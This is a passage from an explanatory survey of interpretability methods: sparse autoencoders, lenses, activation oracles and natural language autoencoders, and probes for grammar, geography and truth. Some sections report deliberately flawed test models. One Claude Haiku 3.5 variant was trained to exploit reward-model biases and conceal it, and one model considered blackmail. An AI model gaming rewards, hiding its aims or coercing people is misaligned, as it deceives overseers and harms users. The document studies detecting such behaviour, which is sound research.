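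In comparisons on Gemma models, JumpReLU gave the best reconstructions for a given number of active latents. However, Barez and colleagues warn that better reconstructions don't reliably make a dictionary more useful for other tasks. Comparisons with the original L1 design also somewhat overstate its successors' advantage, since part of the improvement comes from removing shrinkage and isn't evidence that the directions are better.

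### Transcoders and crosscoders

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation but not the computation that produced it. A transcoder has almost the same structure, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. Its encoder therefore shows what must be present before the layer for a latent to fire, and its decoder shows what the latent adds afterwards. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. Researchers can then replace every MLP in a model with these latents and trace how one leads to another. This takes a lot of computation, since an 18-layer model needs 171 decoders, and the result is still a rough approximation. In a test on a model of that size, the replacement gave the same most likely next token as the original on only about half of the prompts.

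A crosscoder sums contributions from the activations of several layers to compute a single list of latents, then reconstructs each layer with a separate decoder. If a feature persists from layer 5 to layer 20, separate autoencoders, one per layer, would find it up to 16 times, and someone would have to work out that these were the same feature. In a crosscoder, it can be a single latent, and the length of its direction in each layer's decoder shows how strong it is there. Researchers also train crosscoders on two models together to find which features the models share and which only one has.

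### The dictionaries of 2026

Training a dictionary for every layer of a large model takes a lot of computing power, so most researchers rely on published ones. Two sets from 2026 cover Alibaba's models. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) came out in May. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) described theirs in June in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* and promised to release the weights "in the coming months".

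| | *Qwen-Scope* | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Seven from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series, up to 35 billion parameters | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B, tuned to follow instructions |
| Places | Residual stream, all layers | Residual stream, MLP and attention outputs, all layers (8B: residual stream, first nine layers) |
| Latents per dictionary | 32,000 to 128,000 | 16,000 or 65,000 |
| Active latents per activation | 50 or 100 | 80 or 160 on average (target) |
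| Type | TopK | JumpReLU |
| Training text | Sampled from in-house pretraining data | FineWeb-Edu, a public collection |

For Qwen3 1.7B, the larger dictionaries cover three places in each of 28 layers and have about 5.5 million latents in total, enough to reach the "millions" in the title. Because He and colleagues trained each dictionary separately, a feature that persists through the residual stream could be counted many times.

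They measured the quality of the dictionaries in two ways. One is the fraction of variance explained,

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − mean of h‖²),

which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a copy no better than always answering with the average activation. The other is how much worse the language model predicts text when the copies replace its activations. The two measures don't always agree. Allowing 160 active latents instead of 80 made little difference to the variance explained but generally helped the model's predictions. More latents in the dictionary didn't always help. For attention outputs, the dictionaries with 65,000 latents preserved the model's predictions less consistently than those with 16,000, perhaps because they had split stable features into less reliable pieces.

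Neither measure shows that the latents are interpretable, despite the paper's title. He and colleagues studied latents for refusing requests but didn't otherwise examine what the latents stand for. They list automated labelling as future work.

### How a latent gets its name

Because there are so many latents, researchers use a language model for most of the labelling. A program collects the texts on which a latent is most active, marks the tokens where it fires, and prompts the language model to describe what they have in common. To score the description, the program gives it to a language model along with new text, and the model predicts how active the latent will be on each token. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the latent's true activity. A score of 1 means the description predicts the activity perfectly, and 0 means it doesn't help predict it.

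Cunningham and colleagues published the results for the first five latents in one dictionary, which gives a fairer impression than a selection of the best. GPT-4's description "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55. "Legal terms and court case references" sounds just as convincing but scored only 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. On average, the latents scored higher than individual entries of the residual stream, random directions and directions found by two older methods that don't use labels. Their lead shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last one. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the scoring method may partly explain this, because many late features are best explained by their effect on the output, and GPT-4 was given only the input.

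Bricken and colleagues changed the test by taking half of the excerpts from across the latent's whole range of activation strengths. A sparse latent is inactive on most random text, so when a test mixes only the strongest examples with random ones, a description can score well just by separating strong activity from none. They also asked Claude to judge from the description which tokens the latent would make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

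Leaving out the score is risky. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) had GPT5-mini describe 36,864 latents of SmolLM2, a small open model, from the 16 strongest contexts for each. Their prompt marked the active token with double angle brackets. Several descriptions include these brackets in what the latent responds to, such as short interface tokens "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup". GPT5-mini almost certainly mistook the researchers' marks for part of the text. Testing the descriptions on unmarked text could have exposed this, but Marcílio-Jr and Eler instead grouped the latents by how similar their descriptions were. Latents could therefore be grouped together because their descriptions shared a mistake.

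Someone who already has a property in mind can skip the descriptions. *Qwen-Scope* explains how to run texts with and without the property through the autoencoder and pick the latents whose average activity differs most. This method needs labeled texts, so it shares the main weakness of probing, which is that correlated properties can mislead the search. But it uses the labels only to choose among latents that the autoencoder learned without them.

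### Reading a latent from the model's weights

A description based on texts covers when a latent is active, but not what it does. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, propose to work that out from the weights alone. Multiplying a latent's encoder weights by the matrix that turns each token into its starting vector shows which input tokens activate the latent. Multiplying its decoder direction by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits shows which output tokens it makes more likely. Liu and Deng also multiply the decoder direction by the weights of the next attention layer, to see whether the latent affects where that layer gets its information.

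Liu and Deng call a latent semantic if the ten tokens it favours most are spelled alike and have similar vectors in the model, and if its effect is concentrated on few tokens. About 24% of latents in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B passed all three tests for output tokens. These percentages depend heavily on the thresholds. The researchers set each threshold so that half of the latents in one chosen layer would pass that test, which means 12.5% would pass all three in that layer even if the tests were unrelated.

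The pattern across layers is more informative, and it changed little when they moved the thresholds. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no latents in the early layers favoured a coherent group of output tokens, but over half did in the last layer. The pattern was reversed for input tokens. This supports Cunningham and colleagues' suspicion that latents in late layers are hard to describe well from input text alone.

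Liu and Deng also checked that the weights predict real effects. They removed semantic latents one at a time and measured the change in the logit of each latent's most favoured token. For comparison, they removed a non-semantic latent of matching size that was active at the same position. The semantic latent had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. Removing latents that the weights had linked to attention changed the next layer's attention far more than removing comparable latents did.

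The method is least informative about abstract features. There is no reason to expect a latent that tracks whether a statement is true, or who is speaking, to favour ten tokens with similar spellings, so it would probably fail the test for being semantic. It might appear in the attention results, but these would show only that it helps direct attention, not which property it represents.

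## Can an activation be translated into words?

Liu and Deng found the tokens that a latent favours by multiplying its direction by the model's output matrix, which turns the final residual stream into logits. The same multiplication works on a whole activation from any layer and gives a ranked list of words without labels or a trained dictionary. Other methods insert the activation into a language model that describes it in sentences. Sentences can express much more than a list of words, but the language model can make things up.

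### Reading activations with the output matrix

The simplest method is the logit lens, which a pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, published in 2020. It computes

logits = Uh,

where h is an activation from an intermediate layer and U is the output matrix. Barez and colleagues describe the result as what the model would predict if its computation stopped at that layer.

*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on Hugging Face, applies the lens to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". To continue with "eight legs", the model has to identify the animal as a spider, although the word "spider" isn't in the prompt. In the middle layers, the lens shows only generic continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". The words "spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

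The word "spider" may appear so late because the output matrix is suited only to the last layer's activations. Layers add information to the residual stream, but they also change which directions represent which concepts. An early activation can therefore contain a concept that the output matrix can't decode.

The tuned lens corrects for this with a separate adjustment at each layer:

logits = U(Wₗh + bₗ).

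Researchers train the matrix Wₗ and the constants bₗ to make the resulting probabilities match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The tuned lens is therefore good at predicting the answer early, but it often fails to show the steps that lead there. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) tests it on a prompt that Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers with "red" after the intermediate step "Mars". From 38% of the way through the layers, the tuned lens ranked "red" first at every layer. In the first third of the model, its advantage over the logit lens came entirely from bₗ, which is the same for every input and so doesn't depend on the activation.

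### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and their co-authors, most of them at Anthropic, proposed a different correction. They measure how a small change to an activation affects what the model computes later. For an activation h(l, t) at layer l and position t, this effect is a matrix of derivatives, or Jacobian. Each of its entries gives the change in one number of a final-layer activation for a small increase in one number of h(l, t). The lens uses the average of these matrices:

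Jₗ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t) over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ at or after t.

To read an activation h, one multiplies it by this average and then applies the model's usual output steps:

readout = softmax(U · norm(Jₗh)),

where norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output matrix. Replacing Jₗ with the identity matrix, which changes nothing, gives the logit lens. The researchers averaged over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, although 10 texts were enough to beat the two older lenses. For Sonnet 4.5 they took the derivatives of the second-to-last layer instead of the last, because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier.

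The average is necessary because a derivative from one prompt mixes the direction's general effect with effects specific to that prompt. Suppose a direction represents Spanish. In a prompt that asks for the capital of the country where a language originated, strengthening this direction might raise the logit of "Madrid" by 5 and the logit of "Spanish" by 1. In nine prompts on other subjects, it might raise "Spanish" by 1 and leave "Madrid" unchanged. Judging by the first prompt alone, we would think the direction means "Madrid". Over all ten, "Spanish" gains 1 on average and "Madrid" only 0.5. The average favours words that the direction makes the model more likely to produce across many contexts, at the current position or later.

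When Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply", it counted to five. Meanwhile, the readouts included "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". In another test, they told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the readout was "arithmetic" in earlier layers, "nine" and then "seven" in later ones, and the rest of "crookedly" in the last few. On the spider prompt in *J-Space*, the Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24, before the logit lens showed the word at all.

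These examples can easily seem convincing because the reader already knows what to look for. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues therefore also built six sets of prompts with intermediate concepts that they knew in advance and that were neither in the prompt nor the next word. The Jacobian lens ranked these concepts higher than both other lenses did on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. It was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, which fits its purpose. All the concepts were single-token words, so the test doesn't show how well the lenses would do on other concepts.

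The Jacobian lens's restriction to single tokens is a serious limitation. In a scenario where the model considers blackmail, the lens shows the fragments "black" and "ext", and the reader has to guess the rest. The researchers also built a variant for about 12,700 common words, including longer ones. They had Claude write passages that each word would naturally continue, then averaged the activations at the ends of those passages. This variant does show "blackmail", but like the tuned lens it sometimes shows the answer too early. Neither version shows how concepts relate. For example, a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't indicate that a spider has eight legs.

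In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise. The researchers don't know whether the model has yet to form concepts that it could put into words or already stores them in a form that the averaged derivatives can't recover.

Even in the middle layers, a missing word is weak evidence that a feature is absent. When Sonnet 4.5 was asked to continue a passage in the past tense, it chose a suitable next word, but "past" never appeared in the readout. When it was asked when the events in the same passage took place, "past" did appear. The model tracked tense both times, but the lens showed this only when the model had to name the tense. The few word directions active at once account for at most 10% of the variance in activations, and suppressing this part mainly harms multi-step reasoning and leaves fluency largely intact. The lens is therefore better suited to finding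 concepts the model might mention than to listing all its abstract features.

### Asking a language model about an activation

A language model can describe an activation in more than one token. In Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, a researcher runs the model on a prompt such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?" and replaces the activation at the question mark with the one to be explained. The pattern in the prompt makes the model likely to continue with a word for what the new activation represents. The researcher can use other prompts to get related facts, such as the largest city of the country that an activation represents. The method needs no extra training when the same model produces and describes the activation. But Barez and colleagues point out that the model never encountered transplanted activations during training, so it may lose or distort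 what they contain.

LatentQA trains the describing model for the task, using examples that each contain an activation, a question and the correct answer. The researchers know the correct answer because they choose the instruction given to the original model, such as "please try to evoke a brief sense of triumphant hubris", and save the activations it produces. They then ask the describing model how the assistant will craft its responses, and train it to answer that the responses will convey self-assured victory.

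*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) added more varied training, including classification tasks and predicting the text around an activation. Each addition improved the results, even on kinds of questions that the training hadn't covered. One test used a model trained to play Taboo by hinting at a secret word, "tree", without saying it. The oracle identified both the model's goal and the secret word from the activations.

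The question itself can suggest an answer, though. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that rewording a question changed their own oracles' scores by about 10%. When they asked why a model had answered a request about electronic locks as it did, one oracle gave a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names. They had trained their oracles on a single narrow dataset, which probably made the problem worse.

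### Natural language autoencoders

The same group, mostly at Anthropic, therefore developed a method that needs no questions. A natural language autoencoder has a structure like that of a sparse autoencoder, but with a text in place of the list of latents. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer V receives an activation h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor R receives only the description and tries to output the original activation. Training minimizes the average of

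‖h − R(z)‖², where V writes z from h.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. Choosing words is a series of discrete steps with no usable gradient, so the verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes those with lower reconstruction error more likely.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to make sense, and in some early runs they turned into garbled text while the reconstruction improved. The researchers now first train both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of ordinary texts when asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They also penalize the verbalizer for drifting too far from the style of these summaries. The descriptions may therefore partly reflect Claude's ideas about how language models think.

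After this initial training, the descriptions typically explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning raised that to 60% to 80%. Another language model could answer more questions about the original text from the later descriptions, although some gains were small. For Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy at classifying properties of the text rose from 83% to 86%. The method requires a lot of computation. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, and each description takes far longer to compute than a probe's answer.

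To test whether the descriptions help, the researchers gave an automated auditor a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden flaw. The model was first trained on documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which claimed that the reward models used in AI training share 52 biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. It was then trained to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. The auditor, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the model and use tools. The auditor succeeded if it found that the model knew about these biases as a documented phenomenon.

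Auditors with the autoencoder could identify this root cause without access to any training data. The autoencoder also improved the success rate of auditors who could search all the data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in either case. But auditors who could search only the pretraining data found the fictitious study almost at once, and the autoencoder added nothing. The autoencoder also did little to help auditors find more of the individual biases. The researchers had changed an existing grading scheme to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which is reasonable for this test but favours tools that produce such evidence.

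### When the description is invented

The describing model can produce a correct description without reading it directly from the activation. It may already know the answer, or it may recover the original prompt from the activation and answer from that. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested both possibilities in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*

First, they repeated a common test with questions such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B, a LatentQA decoder averaged 64% and Patchscopes 38%. Llama also scored 64% when given the prompt and the question but no activations. They then trained another model to reconstruct the prompt from the activations and had Llama answer from this reconstruction. On most of the questions, this did about as well as the LatentQA decoder. A good score on this test therefore shows only that the activations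 preserve the prompt.

For a better test, the researchers trained a model on facts about fictional people that were not in the describing model's training data. In one version, the facts fit stereotypes about the people's names. In a second, they shuffled the facts among the people, and in a third, they made up both the names and the answers. The table shows the accuracy at identifying each person's country.

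| Facts about the people | Prompt only | Patchscopes | LatentQA decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the name | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Shuffled | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Entirely made up | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The decoder did well only when it could guess from the name. The reverse test paired a decoder that knew the made-up facts with a model that didn't. The decoder still gave the "correct" answers in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the question. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so guessing could explain the lowest of these scores, but 45% is hard to explain that way. The zeros in the table are less conclusive, because the facts may also be hard to find in the activations. In a related version of the test, a linear probe on the activations scored only 18% to 38%.

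The auditing result is open to the same doubt. The verbalizer began as a copy of the flawed Haiku model, so its weights also held information about the fictitious study. When it mentioned the study, it may have drawn on those weights instead of the activation. This hardly matters to an auditor, since the information came from the flawed model either way, but it weakens the result as evidence of what a particular activation contains. Some evidence suggests that the activation did matter. Autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models, and such a difference between layers would be less likely if the verbalizer relied only on its weights.

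Another problem with natural language autoencoders is that a false description can be useful for reconstruction. In an example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the verbalizer claimed that a text about Korean historical records referred to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a real source that the text didn't mention. The false claim can still direct the reconstructor towards activations for Korean history. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues more generally that successful reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, but doesn't show that the description is true.

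Such errors are very common. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, had a language model check the descriptions from four publicly released autoencoders against the original texts. Between 76% and 93% of the claims either contradicted the text or had no support in it. One text stated that Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, but a description of it gave the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The descriptions still conveyed the subject well enough that the checking model, using them alone, could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

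The percentages probably overstate the number of false claims about the activations. A correct statement that the model is planning to rhyme with "rabbit" would count as unsupported if the word hadn't yet appeared in the text. But this doesn't explain the three wrong names given for one singer. It is unclear whether training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, while Lek and colleagues retrained the method on three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing errors increased as reconstruction improved.

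Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims in the descriptions were more often true when they concerned the general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred at neighbouring positions. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so this test can't establish whether a particular claim is true. To look for a hidden code between the two models, they paraphrased the descriptions, reordered them and translated them into French. The reconstruction became only slightly worse, so it depended mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

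The reconstruction score needs controls too. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) compares each reconstruction with activations from other texts to show how high a score would be by chance. It also scores the descriptions with a second reconstructor that wasn't trained alongside the verbalizer and so can't have learned its private conventions.

Lek and colleagues changed the training objective because the usual one can fail to reward correct information. If an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), the description "horizontal" rules out two of these, but the average of the remaining two is still (0, 0), so the reconstructor's best guess doesn't improve. Their version, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either (1, 0)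 or (0, 1), then "horizontal" shows that it came from (1, 0). On Gemma 3 12B, Flow-NLA lowered the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78% to 61%, with about the same accuracy on questions about the text.

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) instead accept that much of what one can recover from an activation is the original text. Their method reconstructs that text, and a separate model then answers questions from the reconstruction, which users can inspect. The method recovered the gist up to 17.1 percentage points better than the strongest alternative. However, reconstructing the input does little to reveal what the model has added to it, such as a plan or a suspicion about the user.

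Claims of that sort can't be checked against the original text, so the best evidence comes from outside the description. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and even before the prompt's one plausible cue, the word "vodka". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. They suspected that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the data and found examples of this mistake.

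## Which abstract features have been found?

In 2015 and 2016, researchers who inspected recurrent networks by hand found individual neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets, line length and negation, as Barez and colleagues recount. Probes and sparse autoencoders have since found many more features, including more abstract ones, such as grammatical gender, latitude, fear, the truth of a statement and bugs in computer code. Researchers have changed some of these features and seen the model's output change, but for others they have only shown that a probe can read the property.

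### Grammar shared between languages

English and Turkish mark plurals with different endings. If a model has a general feature for plural, the same direction should be active for plurals in both languages. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for such features in the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, which Meta trained on more than 90% English text, and Aya 23, a model designed for 23 languages.

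They used sentences from those 23 languages that linguists had labelled with each word's number, gender, tense and other properties. For each property and language, they trained a linear probe on activations from the middle layer. They also trained a sparse autoencoder on that layer and used gradients to estimate how much each latent contributed to each probe's output. The 32 most influential latents for each language overlapped by up to 50% between languages. One latent was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

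The measured overlap may be somewhat too high. The autoencoders' training text was mostly English, so they had few examples from which to learn latents specific to Turkish or Hindi, even if the model has such features.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested how much the probes relied on shared latents by ablating all those that were influential in at least two languages. In Llama 3, the probes' average accuracy fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of these latents lowered accuracy to 64%, so the probes relied mostly on a small set of very general latents. But the researchers had chosen the latents for their influence on the probes, so some loss of accuracy was almost guaranteed. The test also didn't measure how ablation affects the words the model produces.

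A translation test gives better evidence that the model uses these features. The researchers had the model translate short sentences between English, French, German and Turkish while they set one latent to a multiple of its highest normal value. They then used their probes to check whether the translation had changed, for example from present to past tense. Changing one latent often changed the intended property and rarely affected the others they tested. For some properties, though, one latent was often not enough, and some interventions produced nonsense. They also had to tune the strength of the intervention for each property and language.

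In the same study, some latents with a large effect on a probe had little effect on what the model wrote. A property can therefore be decodable even when the model makes little use of it.

Some latents also belong to more than one property. On average, the shared latents for two different grammatical values overlapped by about 14%, but those for "singular" and "masculine" overlapped by 41%. This is partly because words such as the French "il" mark both.

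### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a map of the world from Llama 2. They ran nearly 40,000 place names, such as "Caspian Sea" and "St. Peter's Basilica", through the model and saved the activation at the last token of each name. They then trained a linear probe to predict each place's latitude and longitude from these activations. They used the same method to predict the locations of places in the United States and New York City, and the dates when historical figures died, when songs, films and books came out, and when the *New York Times* published headlines.

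These probes predict numbers instead of classes, so their score is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average).

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always answers with the average scores 0. For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the results on names held out from training were:

| What the probe predicted | R² |
|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.91 |
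| Places in the United States | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 0.36 |
| Deaths of historical figures | 0.84 |
| Releases of songs, films and books | 0.89 |
| Publication of headlines | 0.75 |

Nonlinear probes did little or no better than linear ones, so most of what a probe could read lay along straight lines in activation space. Days of the week and months, which repeat, form circles instead. Putting ten random tokens in front of a name noticeably lowered the probes' scores, but asking the model for the coordinates hardly changed them.

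But a high R² doesn't prove that the model represents location. Suppose the model represents only which country a place is in. The probe could learn coordinates for each country from the training labels and put every French town in the middle of France. The map would look quite good, but the countries' positions would come from the probe rather than the model.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by training the probe without the places in one country at a time. For each omitted place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Random predictions would give about 50%. For the largest model, the share was 7% when the country was in the training data and 16% when it wasn't. The probe put the omitted countries in roughly the right direction from the rest of the world, but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark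 call this weak evidence that the model represents position, because a hierarchy of regions could produce a similar result.

For historical figures, leaving out a century barely changed the error, which rose from 11.5% to 11.9%. But this is an easier test, because a probe trained on the 16th and 18th centuries only has to interpolate to place the 17th. For New York City, leaving out a borough raised the error to 43%, not much better than chance.

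To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers looked for neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. One such neuron in the 7-billion-parameter model tracked release dates. The researchers gave the model the title and creator of a famous song, film or book, followed by "was written in 19", and held the neuron's activation at various values. In all three cases, this changed the decade the model predicted.

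They also set four neurons to zero, one at a time, and looked for the Wikipedia passages where the model's predictions worsened most. Without one of the space neurons, the model was much worse at predicting "Europe" in a description of Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. But they listed only the ten worst cases for each neuron, and in most of those for the two time neurons, the model had to predict part of a title, not a date. So it is well established that a probe can read places and dates from these models, but the evidence that the models use this information comes from a handful of neurons and examples.

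### True and false statements

Researchers have looked especially hard for a direction that separates true statements from false ones, because it could reveal when a model writes something it internally represents as false. Levinstein and Herrmann found that some early truth probes stopped working on statements containing "not", which suggested that the probes had detected something that only correlates with truth.

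In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built sets of simple true and false statements about city locations ("The city of Paris is in France"), versions of these with "not", translations of Spanish words, and comparisons of numbers. To find where Llama 2 might store whether a statement is true, they took a prompt about whether Chicago is in Canada and replaced its activations, one at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto. Activations at the end of the statement strongly affected whether the model answered "TRUE", so they trained their probes on activations from that position.

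In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" classified the Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy. The comparisons and translations differ in both topic and sentence structure, so the probes must rely on something fairly general.

Negated statements help rule out the possibility that the feature that separates true from false statements is really how probable the text is. True sentences are often more probable than false ones, but after "The city of Paris is not in", the model considers "France" the most probable country, even though it makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to separate likely from unlikely text that made no factual claims. On some of the true/false sets, these probes did worse than chance.

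For the intervention, they added the truth direction to the activations of a false statement and measured how far this moved the model's verdict:

effect = (D* − D₋) / (D₊ − D₋).

Here D is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". D₋ is its value for false statements, D₊ for true ones, and D* for false statements after the intervention. If D₋ is −0.60, D₊ is 0.80 and D* is 0.59, the effect is 1.19 / 1.40 = 0.85, which means the intervention moved D 85% of the way from its value for false statements to its value for true ones.

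For the 13-billion-parameter model, one direction was computed as a difference of means from statements about cities and their negations. Adding it to false statements in the Spanish translations had an effect of 0.85, and subtracting it from true ones had an effect of 0.97 in the opposite direction. The direction from a trained probe had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52, although the two were about equally accurate as classifiers. Accuracy was therefore a poor indicator of which direction the model uses.

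The intervention doesn't single out truth as clearly as its large effects suggest. In the same model, a difference of means between likely and unlikely text had effects of 0.70 and 0.54, although it classified truth poorly. Marks and Tegmark suggest this happened because true translations are nearly always probable too. Since all the statements were uncontroversial, the direction might also represent what people commonly believe.

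Later studies have narrowed the claim. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on plain statements about cities were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward, but from layer 4 to layer 10 they labelled almost every true negated statement false and almost every false one true. Marks and Tegmark had already suggested one possible explanation, which is that the model first represents whether two things belong together. Paris and Australia don't, so a probe that relies on that representation would label "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false.

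By the middle layers, the same training produced a probe that also worked on negated statements. This helps explain why earlier studies disagreed, since many had examined a single layer. In 2024, Bürger and colleagues proposed that models represent truth with two directions, one that reverses when a statement is negated and one that doesn't. Poulis and colleagues found that the two were about equally important at layer 12, the layer Bürger's team had studied, but that the reversing direction dominated in earlier layers and faded in later ones.

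The choice of model also matters. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) used Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters to test the hypothesis that a probe's success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe. It counts any result better than chance as successful generalization, which is a weak standard. According to Poulis and colleagues, it found that probes transferred well to simple logical variations and less well to harder question-answering sets.

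The researchers suspected that the difficulty came from the number of steps needed to check a statement. They tested this with statements about how many cities in a list are in a given country. With two cities, the model can check whether both are there, but with five it has to count. On the five-city statements, a probe trained on statements of the same kind reached an AUROC of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance, while a probe trained on the two-city statements reached only 0.57. The model's activations contained the answer, but not along the direction that worked for the easier task. Multi-step arithmetic caused similar trouble. The harder statements were also longer, which may account for some of the drop.

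Other results from the same experiments support a more general feature. A probe trained on single sums, such as "37 + 15 = 52", reached 0.96 on statements about cities at layer 25, and 1.0 when the prompt asked the model to judge the statement. However, adding such a question also changed the truth directions, which for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those found without it. A probe trained on bare statements could therefore fail once a user asks a question. These results are evidence only about decoding, because Poulis and colleagues didn't change any activations.

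*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. It tests statements that are true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a fiction, or as a matter of ethics, along with several kinds of lying. Probes trained on one kind often transferred poorly to another, but a probe trained on all of them did well. The paper proposes that models have truth directions at many levels of generality, from broad directions to those that work in a single domain. In its interventions, the domain-specific directions steered the models more effectively. If that holds up, the general direction is easier to use as a detector, but the model's answers depend more on the narrow ones.

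Training on text could plausibly produce such directions because they help with prediction. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on artificial data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false with false. The network first memorized individual facts and later learned to separate true statements from false ones along a line, which improved its predictions of what came next.

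### Bridges, bugs and functions in Claude 3 Sonnet

Researchers chose in advance to look for grammar, geography and truth. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) instead trained three sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model from March 2024, and then examined the latents that the autoencoders had learned. The autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and all three were trained on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and together these active latents explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations.

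The most famous latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Almost all of its strongest activations were on mentions of the bridge, and weaker ones also occurred on similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. When the researchers gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Russian, Greek and Vietnamese, this latent had the highest average activation in each language. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text, so it can't merely be detecting the English name.

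The researchers then held the latent at ten times its highest normal value, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the latent has a specific effect on the output. But it never reaches that value in ordinary use, so the test doesn't measure how much it contributes at normal strength.

The code-error latent is a better example of abstraction, because Templeton and colleagues tested several narrower explanations. They first saw it fire on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in a Python program. It also fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme, so it isn't specific to Python. Misspelled words in English prose didn't activate it, which rules out a general spelling-mistake detector. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs, which involve no misspelling. The researchers concluded that it represents a broad range of errors in code, though probably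 not all of them.

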